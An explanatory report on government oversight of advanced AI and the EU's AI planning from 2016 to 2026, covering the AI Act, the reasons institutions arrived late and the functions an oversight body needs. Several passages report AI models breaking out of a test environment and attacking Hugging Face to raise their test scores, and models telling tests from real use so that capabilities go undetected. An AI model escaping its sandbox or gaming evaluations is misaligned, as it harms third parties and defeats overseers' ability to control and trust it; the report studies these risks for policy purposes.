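# Government oversight of advanced AI and the European Union's AI planning, 2016 to 2026

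## Advanced AI, long-term risk and how the EU makes policy

Government oversight of advanced AI is the work of public institutions that monitor the most capable artificial intelligence systems and intervene when those systems become dangerous. States have regulated software, medical devices and personal data for decades, but advanced AI is different because the harm could be severe, widespread and hard to undo, and some of it would come from systems that nobody has built yet. No state had an institution to address this problem until 2023. The European Union (EU), whose 27 member countries make much of their economic law together, has a long record of attempts at such oversight. Its parliament asked for an AI agency in 2017. The European Commission, in its online guide *AI Act*, calls the EU's 2024 AI law the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide.

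### Advanced AI and the harm it could do

Advanced AI means AI systems at or beyond the most capable of their day, including future systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" to mean much the same thing. The standard rises as the field advances, so a model that led in 2023 is unremarkable by 2026. This definition never goes out of date, but a government that adopts it needs people who know which systems are the most capable at any given time.

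Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The term is used loosely, and *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, gives "human-level machine intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence" as other names for it. It is better to keep AGI and superintelligence separate. A system that did the work of a competent accountant, programmer and paralegal could count as AGI and still fall well short of the best human experts. A government might prepare quite differently for that than for a system no human could match.

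Long-term risk is the risk of severe, widespread and hard-to-reverse harm from AI more capable than today's. "Long-term" describes how long the harm would last, and AI capable of causing it could be only months away.

EU law has a neighbouring term, "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary document by which companies can show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, reproduces the legal definition. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model. Difficulty of reversal appears in the Code only as a contributing characteristic, so a risk can be systemic in law without being long-term in the sense above. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for something else again,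 such as effects on jobs and on human autonomy.)

The harm comes in three kinds. One is misuse, in which a person uses AI to do deliberate damage. Criminals already use AI-generated content for scams and blackmail. Biological weapons are a much graver case. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

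In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending harm. One example is a chatbot that gives a patient misleading medical advice, a failure that Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights from the same review. If thousands of clinics relied on the same model, that flaw could harm many patients rather than one.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The best-known example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models broke out of the test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain information that would raise their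 test scores.

Whether that was loss of control depends on how the term is defined. It fits the definition just given, which is close to the Code's. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and the July breach had limited immediate consequences. In February 2026 they had written that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The incident does not refute that claim under their strict definition, but it weakens one of their reasons for it, that AI agents could not yet keep up long autonomous operations or adapt to unexpected obstacles. In Booth's account, the agents carried out thousands of actions over a weekend and moved their infrastructure between online services to keep the attack running.

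Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe scenarios: the system is capable of undermining human control, it has a propensity to do so, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The propensity can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended. Experts disagree sharply about how far such failures could go. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

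### A plan, a law and an institution

A government that takes these risks seriously can write a plan, pass a law or set up an institution. A plan states goals and may promise money, but it doesn't bind companies, and the next government can drop it. A law creates duties, but the state needs an institution with its own staff, budget and powers to check whether companies fulfil them.

Laws can also miss important cases. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The Hugging Face breach fell below that threshold, as Booth notes, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

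The claim that no state institution addresses long-term AI risk was accurate until 2023. In October 2023, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* still presented national institutions as an urgent need and described AI governance as lagging behind the technology. The paper did not survey the world's ministries, but such a call would have been unlikely if a suitable body had existed. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit and, at the same time, founded the first national AI safety institute. The summit's agenda, set out in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, included misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Since then the claim has been only partly true, and how far it still holds depends on what counts as an institution.

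A body counts as an oversight institution if it has technical staff, access to models, a way to act on what it finds, and a mandate that covers long-term risk.

Many powerful regulators lack the mandate needed to oversee advanced AI. A data protection authority, for example, can fine an AI company heavily, but it enforces rules on personal data, and a model that helps to design a pathogen may not break any of them.

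Technical staff are people who can run and interpret model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. The number of staff matters, but the test for technical staff sets no minimum. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the EU's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That meets the test, though 36 people may not be enough.

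Evaluators need access to more than the public version of a model, which can hide much of what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* agree to give evaluators, where appropriate, the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

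Oversight bodies can have strong or weak ways to act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At the weak end, an institute tests a model and tells the company or a minister what it found. Both count as a way to act under the lenient reading used here. A test that required the power to compel companies would exclude most national AI safety institutes. The argument for leniency is that an institute without that power can still change the outcome by persuading a company to fix a model before release.

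### Who does what in the EU

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes new laws, and in nearly every field only the Commission may do so. It also enforces some laws itself, among them the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, through a department named the AI Office. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then decide on the proposal. Parliament represents citizens, who elect it, and the Council represents the governments of the member states, as explained by Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*. Neither can pass an ordinary law without the other. The member states thus help to make EU law through the Council, and they also enforce much of it at home and keep every power that the treaties have not given to the EU. (Two similar names cause confusion. The European Council is the meeting of national leaders, which sets political priorities and passes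 no laws, and the Council of Europe is a separate organisation outside the EU.)

According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a new law or agency, but the Commission decides whether to do so and only has to give Parliament its reasons if it declines. Even a large parliamentary majority for an AI agency therefore does not oblige the Commission to propose one.

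After the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament adopts a position at first reading, which has no time limit. If the Council accepts that position, the law passes. If the Council amends it, the proposal goes to a second reading, where each side has three months, with a possible one-month extension. If they still disagree, it goes to a conciliation committee, but more than 85% of laws pass earlier, at the end of the first reading or the beginning of the second.

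Much of that speed comes from trilogues, informal negotiations between representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the Council. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Del Monte writes that they began in the early 1990s to get around gridlock. Parliament later wrote rules for its own side of the talks. Each institution must formally approve any deal, but by then the real bargaining is over. A small group can rewrite an important passage late in the process, which is how the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took their final shape.

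### Plans and binding rules

Most of what the EU published on AI before 2024 had no legal force. This included communications, in which the Commission sets out what it intends or recommends, and coordinated plans, which list aims that the Commission and national governments agree to pursue. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, examined 13 AI governance documents that the EU and other international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and the AI Act was the only binding regulation among them.

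A regulation applies in every member state without further national law, whereas a directive, the EU's other main type of law, sets a goal that each country then writes into its own legislation. A regulation binds companies as well as governments, and individuals can rely on it in national courts. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but companies could ignore them at no legal risk. The AI Act is a regulation, so companies must obey its ban on social scoring, which has been in effect since February 2025.

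Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the European Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it has confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's obligations and prove by other means that it does.

### Defence and national security

The EU has only the powers its members have given it by treaty, and the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has a common defence policy, but governments run it among themselves, mostly by unanimity and outside the ordinary legislative procedure, because armies and intelligence services are the areas in which they least want other countries to outvote them. Their security commitments also differ. Most member states belong to NATO, while Austria and Ireland are neutral,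 and France has its own nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies share secrets only with partners they trust.

This division leaves a large gap in AI oversight. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which is why its definition of systemic risk refers to the market. The Act exempts AI systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office can therefore question a company about a general-purpose model on sale in Europe, but not a member state's army about a system it has built for itself, even though weapons and cyberattacks are among the most serious forms of misuse.

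### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

Golpayegani and colleagues trace the EU's main steps from 2018 to 2024. The dates for autumn 2026 come from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2016 | Mady Delvaux's draft report on robotics, European Parliament |
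| 16 February 2017 | Parliament's resolution on civil law rules on robotics |
| 10 April 2018 | Declaration of cooperation on AI, 25 European countries |
| 7 December 2018 | Coordinated Plan on AI |
| 8 April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal for the AI Act |
| June 2023 | Start of the AI Act trilogues |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
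| 9 December 2023 | Political agreement on the AI Act |
| 24 January 2024 | Commission decision establishing the AI Office |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act's entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans under the AI Act |
| 10 July 2025 | Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Start of duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident |
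| 2 August 2026 | Start of enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office's first formal requests for information |
| October 2026 | First enforcement test, over incidents at AI laboratories |
| 16 November 2026 | Second meeting of the AI Act Advisory Forum |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI "nudification" apps |

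## Why governments had no institution for long-term AI risk

Since the 1950s, researchers have written about machines that might escape human control, but no state had an institution for the problem until November 2023. There are at least seven explanations for the delay, and they lead to different remedies. For example, a government can hire engineers if its officials lacked knowledge, but if they feared losing ground to a rival, it needs an agreement with that rival.

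### Attention before 2023

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library for mentions of existential risks, defined as threats to human civilisation or the survival of humanity. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The count is a rough measure because it depends on vocabulary. Diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for years without calling them existential.

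The UN's vocabulary soon changed. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, a 2021 forum post by finm and ab, notes that the Secretary-General's September 2021 report used the term "existential risk". IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* says that the first UN Global Risk Report, published in July 2025, listed AI among the top risks. The Secretary-General responded by promising a task team on misinformation, standard procedures for global shocks and a second report, none of which gives the UN a way to inspect an AI model.

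The best source on the reasons for this gap is *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), which draws on interviews conducted between late 2019 and 2020. The 16 interviewees all worked on AI or biotechnology policy, and they included civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. Many were sceptical of existing arrangements, and one who wrote AI policy was unsure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. Nathan and Hyams found the interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so the interviews can be used to identify reasons but not to estimate how common each one is.

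### Doubt about the risk

Officials don't create an agency for a danger they think is imaginary, and those who take the danger seriously may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as a safer phrase. Another hoped that in a few years he could describe his work to a general without seeming like "a doomsday prepper". If doubt was the obstacle, institutions should appear as belief in the risk spreads, starting in countries whose leaders share it.

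Belief in the risk has spread since then, at least in Washington. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. "Dozens" is a count, not a share, and the survey came out six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it can't show what officials thought in 2019. At a gathering of US lawmakers described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, Representative Eli Crane asked a panel of experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". But President Trump, whose doubt can outweigh the worries of many officials, has called existential risk from AI a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

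Doubt about the risk probably does not fully explain why governments had no institution for it. Many of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed accepted the danger but saw little prospect of governments acting in time. Nathan and Hyams compare this to climate policy, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science without acting decisively on it.

### Short electoral horizons

A minister who funds an oversight body spends money now to prevent a disaster that might come later, possibly under a successor from another party, and voters rarely reward that. AI also mattered little to voters. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire calls AI policy a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 US presidential election, and AI was not on Gallup's list of the issues that matter most to Americans when he wrote.

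On this account, governments act after a catastrophe, while institutions further from voters act sooner. An adviser whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed in late 2019 cited the US Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as an example of a government acting after a catastrophe. He feared that governments would also wait for a pandemic before preparing for one.

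This account doesn't fit AI well. The United Kingdom founded its institute in November 2023 without a prior AI catastrophe. The European Commission had no comparable body, even though its members don't stand for election to their posts. The interviews also suggest that short horizons have causes other than elections. A UN official complained that international civil servants also chase the news cycle and compete with other agencies for budget. A former government researcher blamed lack of time, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

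### Costs at home, benefits everywhere

If one country pays to make advanced AI safer, everyone benefits. Suppose its oversight body would cost c and lower the expected harm to the world by B, and the country would have suffered a share s of that harm. The world gains if B > c, but the country gains only if sB > c. As an invented example, let B be €100 billion, c €3 billion and s 2%. The country would spend €3 billion to spare itself €2 billion of expected harm, so it does nothing, and the world forgoes a net gain of €97 billion.

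Competition makes this worse, because c then includes any investment or military lead lost to a rival. The director of a non-governmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams that rules in one country might encourage businesses to go elsewhere. Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026) reports that the Speaker made the geopolitical version of this argument weeks after news of the Hugging Face breach. Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) quotes President Trump, on a visit to China, as opposing "anything to control" the technology.

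This argument explains the lack of restrictions well but the lack of observers poorly. A team that tests models without slowing anyone down might cost €50 million. In the example above, the country with a 2% share would benefit overall if the team reduced global harm by more than €2.5 billion. If the argument is right, states would found institutes without giving them the power to compel companies, and small states would prefer to act through an international body. Some evidence supports the second prediction. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway have led a call for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed the call and the EU has backed it.

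### Knowledge inside the companies

Companies build the most capable models, hold the test results and employ most of the people who can interpret them. Officials without this information and expertise may not notice a problem, or may notice it but not know what a public body should do about it. Some of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought policymakers deferred too readily to technical experts on questions that were really political.

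People with quite different priorities complain that the US government has too little expertise in AI. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, calls for rebuilding that expertise for the sake of safety. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that wants the United States to win the AI race, warns in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the government could fall too far behind the private sector to play its part. Its examples include the federal AI testing centre, which has no basis in statute and, in the institute's view, too little money.

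Governments usually acquire expertise by founding an institution and hiring for it, so their ignorance of AI was partly a result of having no such institution, as well as a possible cause. If ignorance were the explanation, the state with the most in-house knowledge should also have acted first. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had funded AI since the 1960s, but the United States still had no oversight body in 2022.

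### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that applies to any new technology. Early on, a government can still steer the technology but can't foresee its effects well enough to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing course is slow and expensive. In *The Pacing Problem Is Structural*, Diallo (2026) notes that the UN's scientific panel on AI describes much the same problem as the "evidence dilemma". Diallo concludes that governments are late because of how they are structured, and would still be late if politicians cared more. If so, democracies and autocracies should both be late to respond, to other technologies as well as AI.

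*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on how to estimate the risks of AI. Nuclear engineers break a possible disaster down into smaller failures, give each a probability and combine them. That works if they can list the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model that people use in open-ended settings. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from companies without defining it, and regulators have to make do with qualitative descriptions.

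But a state can found an institution before it can measure the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind for nuclear power in 1975, but the United States had been licensing civilian reactors since the 1950s. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct and continuing to look for signs of error. A small body that monitors AI and reports its findings would fit that advice well, so the dilemma explains the lack of early rules better than it explains the lack of an early monitoring body.

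### The American assessment of 2024

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act with support from both parties. The act made two officials, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, responsible for having existential and global catastrophic risks assessed for the next 30 years. According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, while a global catastrophic risk need only set back civilisation on a global scale.

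They gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards. The researchers could say much less about AI than about the other five.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
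| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear for past eruptions, weak on timing and place |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust in the near term, less so for later decades |
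| Severe pandemic | Higher because of human behaviour | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |

Willis and colleagues made five recommendations, none of them for a body to oversee AI. One is to develop plans and strategies once an assessment has adequate evidence. They say the assessment of AI lacks it, so a government that followed this official advice would wait, which is an example of the evidence dilemma. They also left the AI entry on response and recovery blank because they considered the pathways to disaster too uncertain. They listed options that would need some public authority, such as monitoring systems after deployment and pausing development until safety protocols exist, but did not say who should have that authority.

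Congress had asked for an assessment, so the lack of an agency does not prove that anyone rejected one. Still, enough legislators took the risk seriously to pass a law before any AI disaster had occurred. This counts against the simplest versions of two explanations: that legislators dismissed the risk, and that governments act only after a disaster.

### Ministries organised by sector

Health ministries deal with diagnostic software, transport ministries with driverless cars and finance ministries with trading algorithms. Loss of control over a general-purpose model is outside the remit of each, and a ministry that claimed responsibility for it would be intruding on the others' remits. A health security specialist told Nathan and Hyams that "turf battles" and "mission creep" defeat any elegant new system. In the United States, Congress gave part of the job to FEMA, whose daily work is dealing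 with hurricanes and floods.

The UN figures fit this explanation. Nuclear war has had its own international bodies since the 1950s, and it accounts for two thirds of the mentions that Boyd and Wilson found. But fear of nuclear war could easily have produced both the bodies and the documents.

If governments lacked an institution for long-term AI risk because no ministry was responsible for the subject, one should appear when a head of government takes it up directly. Britain in 2023 seems to fit this explanation, because the prime minister made the AI summit his own project. But personal data also concerns every ministry, and European countries have had data protection authorities since the 1970s. This suggests that a subject with no obvious ministry can still get an institution if enough people want one.

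### Industry pressure

A handful of companies would bear most of the cost of oversight, and they can organise. The people who would benefit are scattered and mostly don't know it. This familiar imbalance is likely to produce weak rules wherever the companies are strong.

Utah, for example, passed an AI law in 2024 that included some narrow disclosure duties, and in 2025 legislators cut some of them back under pressure from Silicon Valley firms, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The case is weak evidence about long-term risk because the outlet is partisan and the rules were about consumer protection. It also involves companies weakening an existing law. To show that company pressure explains the lack of an institution before 2023, one would need to find proposals for an oversight body that companies helped defeat, and few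 governments had got as far as proposing one.

### The case that the absence was reasonable

All seven explanations treat the gap as a failure, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give reasons to think it wasn't one in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were "normal" in that people and institutions adapted to them over decades.

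Their argument depends on separating the invention of a method from the products people build with it and from the spread of those products through society. Laboratories can improve a model in months, but hospitals, banks and courts have to change procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators before they rely on it. If adoption is slow, harm should appear on a small scale first, giving society time to respond. Narayanan adds, in slides on the same argument, that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

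Where the harm occurs also matters. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so the best defences against fraud are in email filters and banks. Existing regulators already supervise many of the places where harm occurs. For example, a medicines agency knows far more about how a diagnostic tool could kill a patient than a new AI agency would.

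Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, highlights Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety laws written now against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature and would solve the wrong problems. They compare the present to the early Industrial Revolution, when it made sense to think about an industrial future but nobody could have foreseen electricity or computers. Recent history supports their argument. An agency founded in 2016 would have studied the leading systems of the day, which were famous for playing Go, and might have written rules that had little to do with the language models that followed. Early rules can also do damage. If a government confines powerful models to a few approved companies, a failure at one of them affects everyone.

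One reply goes to the premise. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. (The same essay allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for a different reason, namely that the West can't afford to slow its own defences while adversaries speed up.)

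A more damaging objection is that some harms don't need wide adoption. Hospitals that adopt new tools slowly protect patients from a bad diagnostic tool, but their caution doesn't stop one person from using a model to design a pathogen, or a model from escaping during a test at the company that built it, as one did in July 2026. No medicines agency or banking supervisor had a role in that test. Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that ordinary computer-crime law covers a break-in and that the damage was limited. Both points are fair, but the law applies after the event, and limited damage in one case is weak evidence that damage will be limited in the next.

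Much of the case against early rules is compatible with a public body that only observes. Narayanan and Kapoor want more technical expertise in government and more research into AI's risks, because both help whichever forecast turns out to be right. Their argument is a good defence of governments' decision not to write rules for superintelligence in 2018, but it does much less to justify employing almost nobody to monitor AI.

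### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Timing is the most useful evidence so far. Electoral cycles, sector ministries and rivalry with China were much the same in November 2023 as in 2019, so they can't by themselves explain why the first institute appeared when it did. Both the technology and opinion about it had changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This suggests that doubt and missing evidence were the main obstacles before 2023. Competition and industry pressure seem more useful for explaining why most of the bodies founded since then can't compel companies to do anything.

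Asteroid defence provides a second comparison. NASA, the US space agency, has had a Planetary Defense Coordination Office since 2016 to find and track dangerous asteroids. The worst impacts come millions of years apart and the whole world shares the benefit of preventing one, so if governments acted only on short horizons and national self-interest, the office wouldn't exist. But asteroid defence has good evidence behind it, an obvious agency to run it and no industry that loses by it, and AI had none of these advantages. The office is also cheap, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks.

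One could study countries with no large AI developer of their own to see whether competition or lobbying better explains why governments withhold powers from their institutes. These governments face less pressure from domestic companies but still worry about losing investment. If they also withhold powers, competition is the better explanation.

Government archives could show why no institution existed more conclusively than the evidence above. If officials thought the risk was not real, the records should show them rejecting proposals on those grounds. If companies lobbied successfully, the records should show meetings with them, after which officials backed away from a proposal. If no office was responsible for the subject, there may be no file. The European Parliament's 2017 request for an AI agency is therefore valuable evidence, because the Commission had to answer it.

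## What an oversight body for advanced AI would need to do

An institution can have technical staff, access to models, a way to act and a mandate covering long-term risk, and still spend its time on the wrong things. Its tasks should follow from its purpose, which is to prevent severe and irreversible harm. To do that, a government has to monitor which powerful systems exist, test whether they are dangerous, and set rules about which test results are unacceptable. It also has to enforce those rules, because companies can otherwise ignore them. These measures will miss some dangers, so the body must be able to respond quickly. Many dangers will come from abroad, so it must also work with other governments.

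The six functions of an oversight body are monitoring, testing, rule-setting, enforcement, emergency response and international coordination. They require different staff and legal powers, and a government can set up some without the others.

### Monitoring

Tracking computing power gives an oversight body its earliest warning of a new advanced model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so a body that knows who owns the chips can learn of a large training run before the model exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that developers report their hardware stockpiles, their models' capabilities and any incidents, and that the law protect employees who report problems. Employees' reports matter because a company can leave unfavourable information out of its official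 report.

An oversight body would need to measure AI capabilities repeatedly. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) gives the example of facial recognition. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and found that they worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. But developers keep updating their products, so a single audit goes out of date, and Whittlestone and Clark recommend continuous testing. This would also let a government compare trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than AI for defending them, the government could put more money into defence.

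Incident reports are most useful if they include near misses. OpenAI chose to disclose the Hugging Face breach, but a monitoring body shouldn't have to rely on voluntary disclosure.

A few dozen analysts and hardware specialists could probably do much of this work. They would need the legal power to demand reports and punish false ones. In 2023, the US government required some reporting without new legislation, through an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on training runs, security and safety tests. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the main objections to this use of the act were weak, but concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI would almost certainly need new legislation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which would have been harder to do with a statute.

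### Testing before release and during internal use

Testing lets the government check what a company reports about its model. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose that testers assess which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how reliably people can control it. They consider a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk compared with what people could do without it. To test whether a model helps novices make a weapon, evaluators therefore need a comparison group of novices working without the model. Evaluators also need enough time and money, because a shallow test can give false assurance.

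Testing a model just before release may be too late, because it may already have done harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. Thieves can also take a model before its release, and limiting access offers little protection. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. Anderljung and colleagues note that within a week users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites.

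*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies use their internal models to speed up AI research, so decisions that outsiders cannot examine determine which models the public gets later, and how soon. The paper also identifies a loophole in laws that regulate "deployment" but exempt "research", because a company can run a model throughout its business and call it research. A better rule would depend on what the model can do and which systems it can access.

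Testers need engineers who are good at drawing out hidden capabilities, secure computers of their own and a legal right to the model and its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why that right matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic, a leading AI company. Their agreement let Anthropic redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence. But its access depended on Anthropic's consent, and its readers cannot check the reasoning. A public body might have to keep the same secrets, but a statutory right of access would let it act on them, and the company couldn't end that access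 after a bad result.

### Rules and thresholds

A threshold is the point at which a duty begins. Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is crude because better methods and data can produce an equally capable model with less of it. Capability thresholds are closer to the danger, but nobody knows whether a model has crossed one until it has been tested. In practice, an oversight body should use computing power to decide which models to examine, and test results to decide what companies may do with them.

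Anderljung and colleagues sketch how the second step could work. A model with no severe risks needs no extra restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, the company limits who can obtain the model's weights and watches for new dangers for perhaps 12 months. If a model has some severe risks but also safe uses, the company releases it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If the company can't be confident enough that safeguards would reduce a severe risk, it withholds the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

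Other rules would be outright bans. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, whose signatories treated some risks as intolerable however well a state managed them. A ban is simpler than a sliding scale, but someone still has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold for one.

This work requires lawyers as well as engineers. The legislature must also delegate the power to issue binding rules, because otherwise the body can only publish advice.

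### Enforcement and emergency response

An enforcement team can first publicly name a company that breaks the rules, then fine it or exclude it from the market. The team needs investigators who can inspect sites and collect evidence that will hold up on appeal. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) explains that agreements with companies can't replace these powers, because a laboratory ordered to stop work it has spent years on can leave the agreement, restructure or move the work to another country. Agreements can still build expertise while legislators write the law.

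The power to stop a model becomes less useful over time. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but an order to the company achieves little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. An order is most useful during training or internal use, so the law must explicitly cover those stages.

Emergencies leave no time for a normal investigation. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked over a weekend, and a body that started investigating on Monday would have missed most of the attack. An emergency team needs people on call, up-to-date contacts at AI companies and cloud providers, and access to activity logs. It also needs the power to order a temporary shutdown before a full hearing, with a court reviewing the order within days. The team should rehearse, because it may otherwise not learn until an emergency that a cloud provider can't be reached at night.

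### Coordination abroad

Most countries have no leading AI developer, so much of the information they need is in other countries. An oversight body that shares its test results can save its partners from repeating the tests, and a warning about an escaped model is useful only if it reaches other countries before the model does. To share information this way, the body needs diplomats who understand the technology and a law that lets officials share confidential information. Proposed international bodies would do some of this work jointly.

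In *Foundations for the Future*, a study of how to build AI institutions, Stix (2021) describes a trade-off over membership. More members bring a wider range of views but take longer to agree and act. A small group of like-minded countries moves faster but may set rules that suit only its members. For emergencies a small group is probably better, because other countries can join later.

### Independence and expertise

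A body can perform all six functions badly. To do them well it needs independence, expertise and the ability to revise its own rules.

An oversight body would need to be independent of ministers as well as companies. Stix observes that whoever commissions an analysis can bias it by choosing the question, even if nobody tampers with the answer. She suggests that a body that develops policy should have a mandate that outlasts election cycles. Such a mandate is hard to achieve. Several governments appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and most of these efforts soon failed.

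An oversight body would need computers as well as expert staff, because officials who can't run their own tests may have to accept what companies tell them about what is technically possible. Outside experts can help, but Stix points out that a body needs knowledgeable staff of its own even to ask them good questions. Salaries are an obstacle to hiring such staff. The Defense Production Act lets US agencies hire outside the normal civil service system and pay more, a simple remedy that other governments could copy.

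### Five designs

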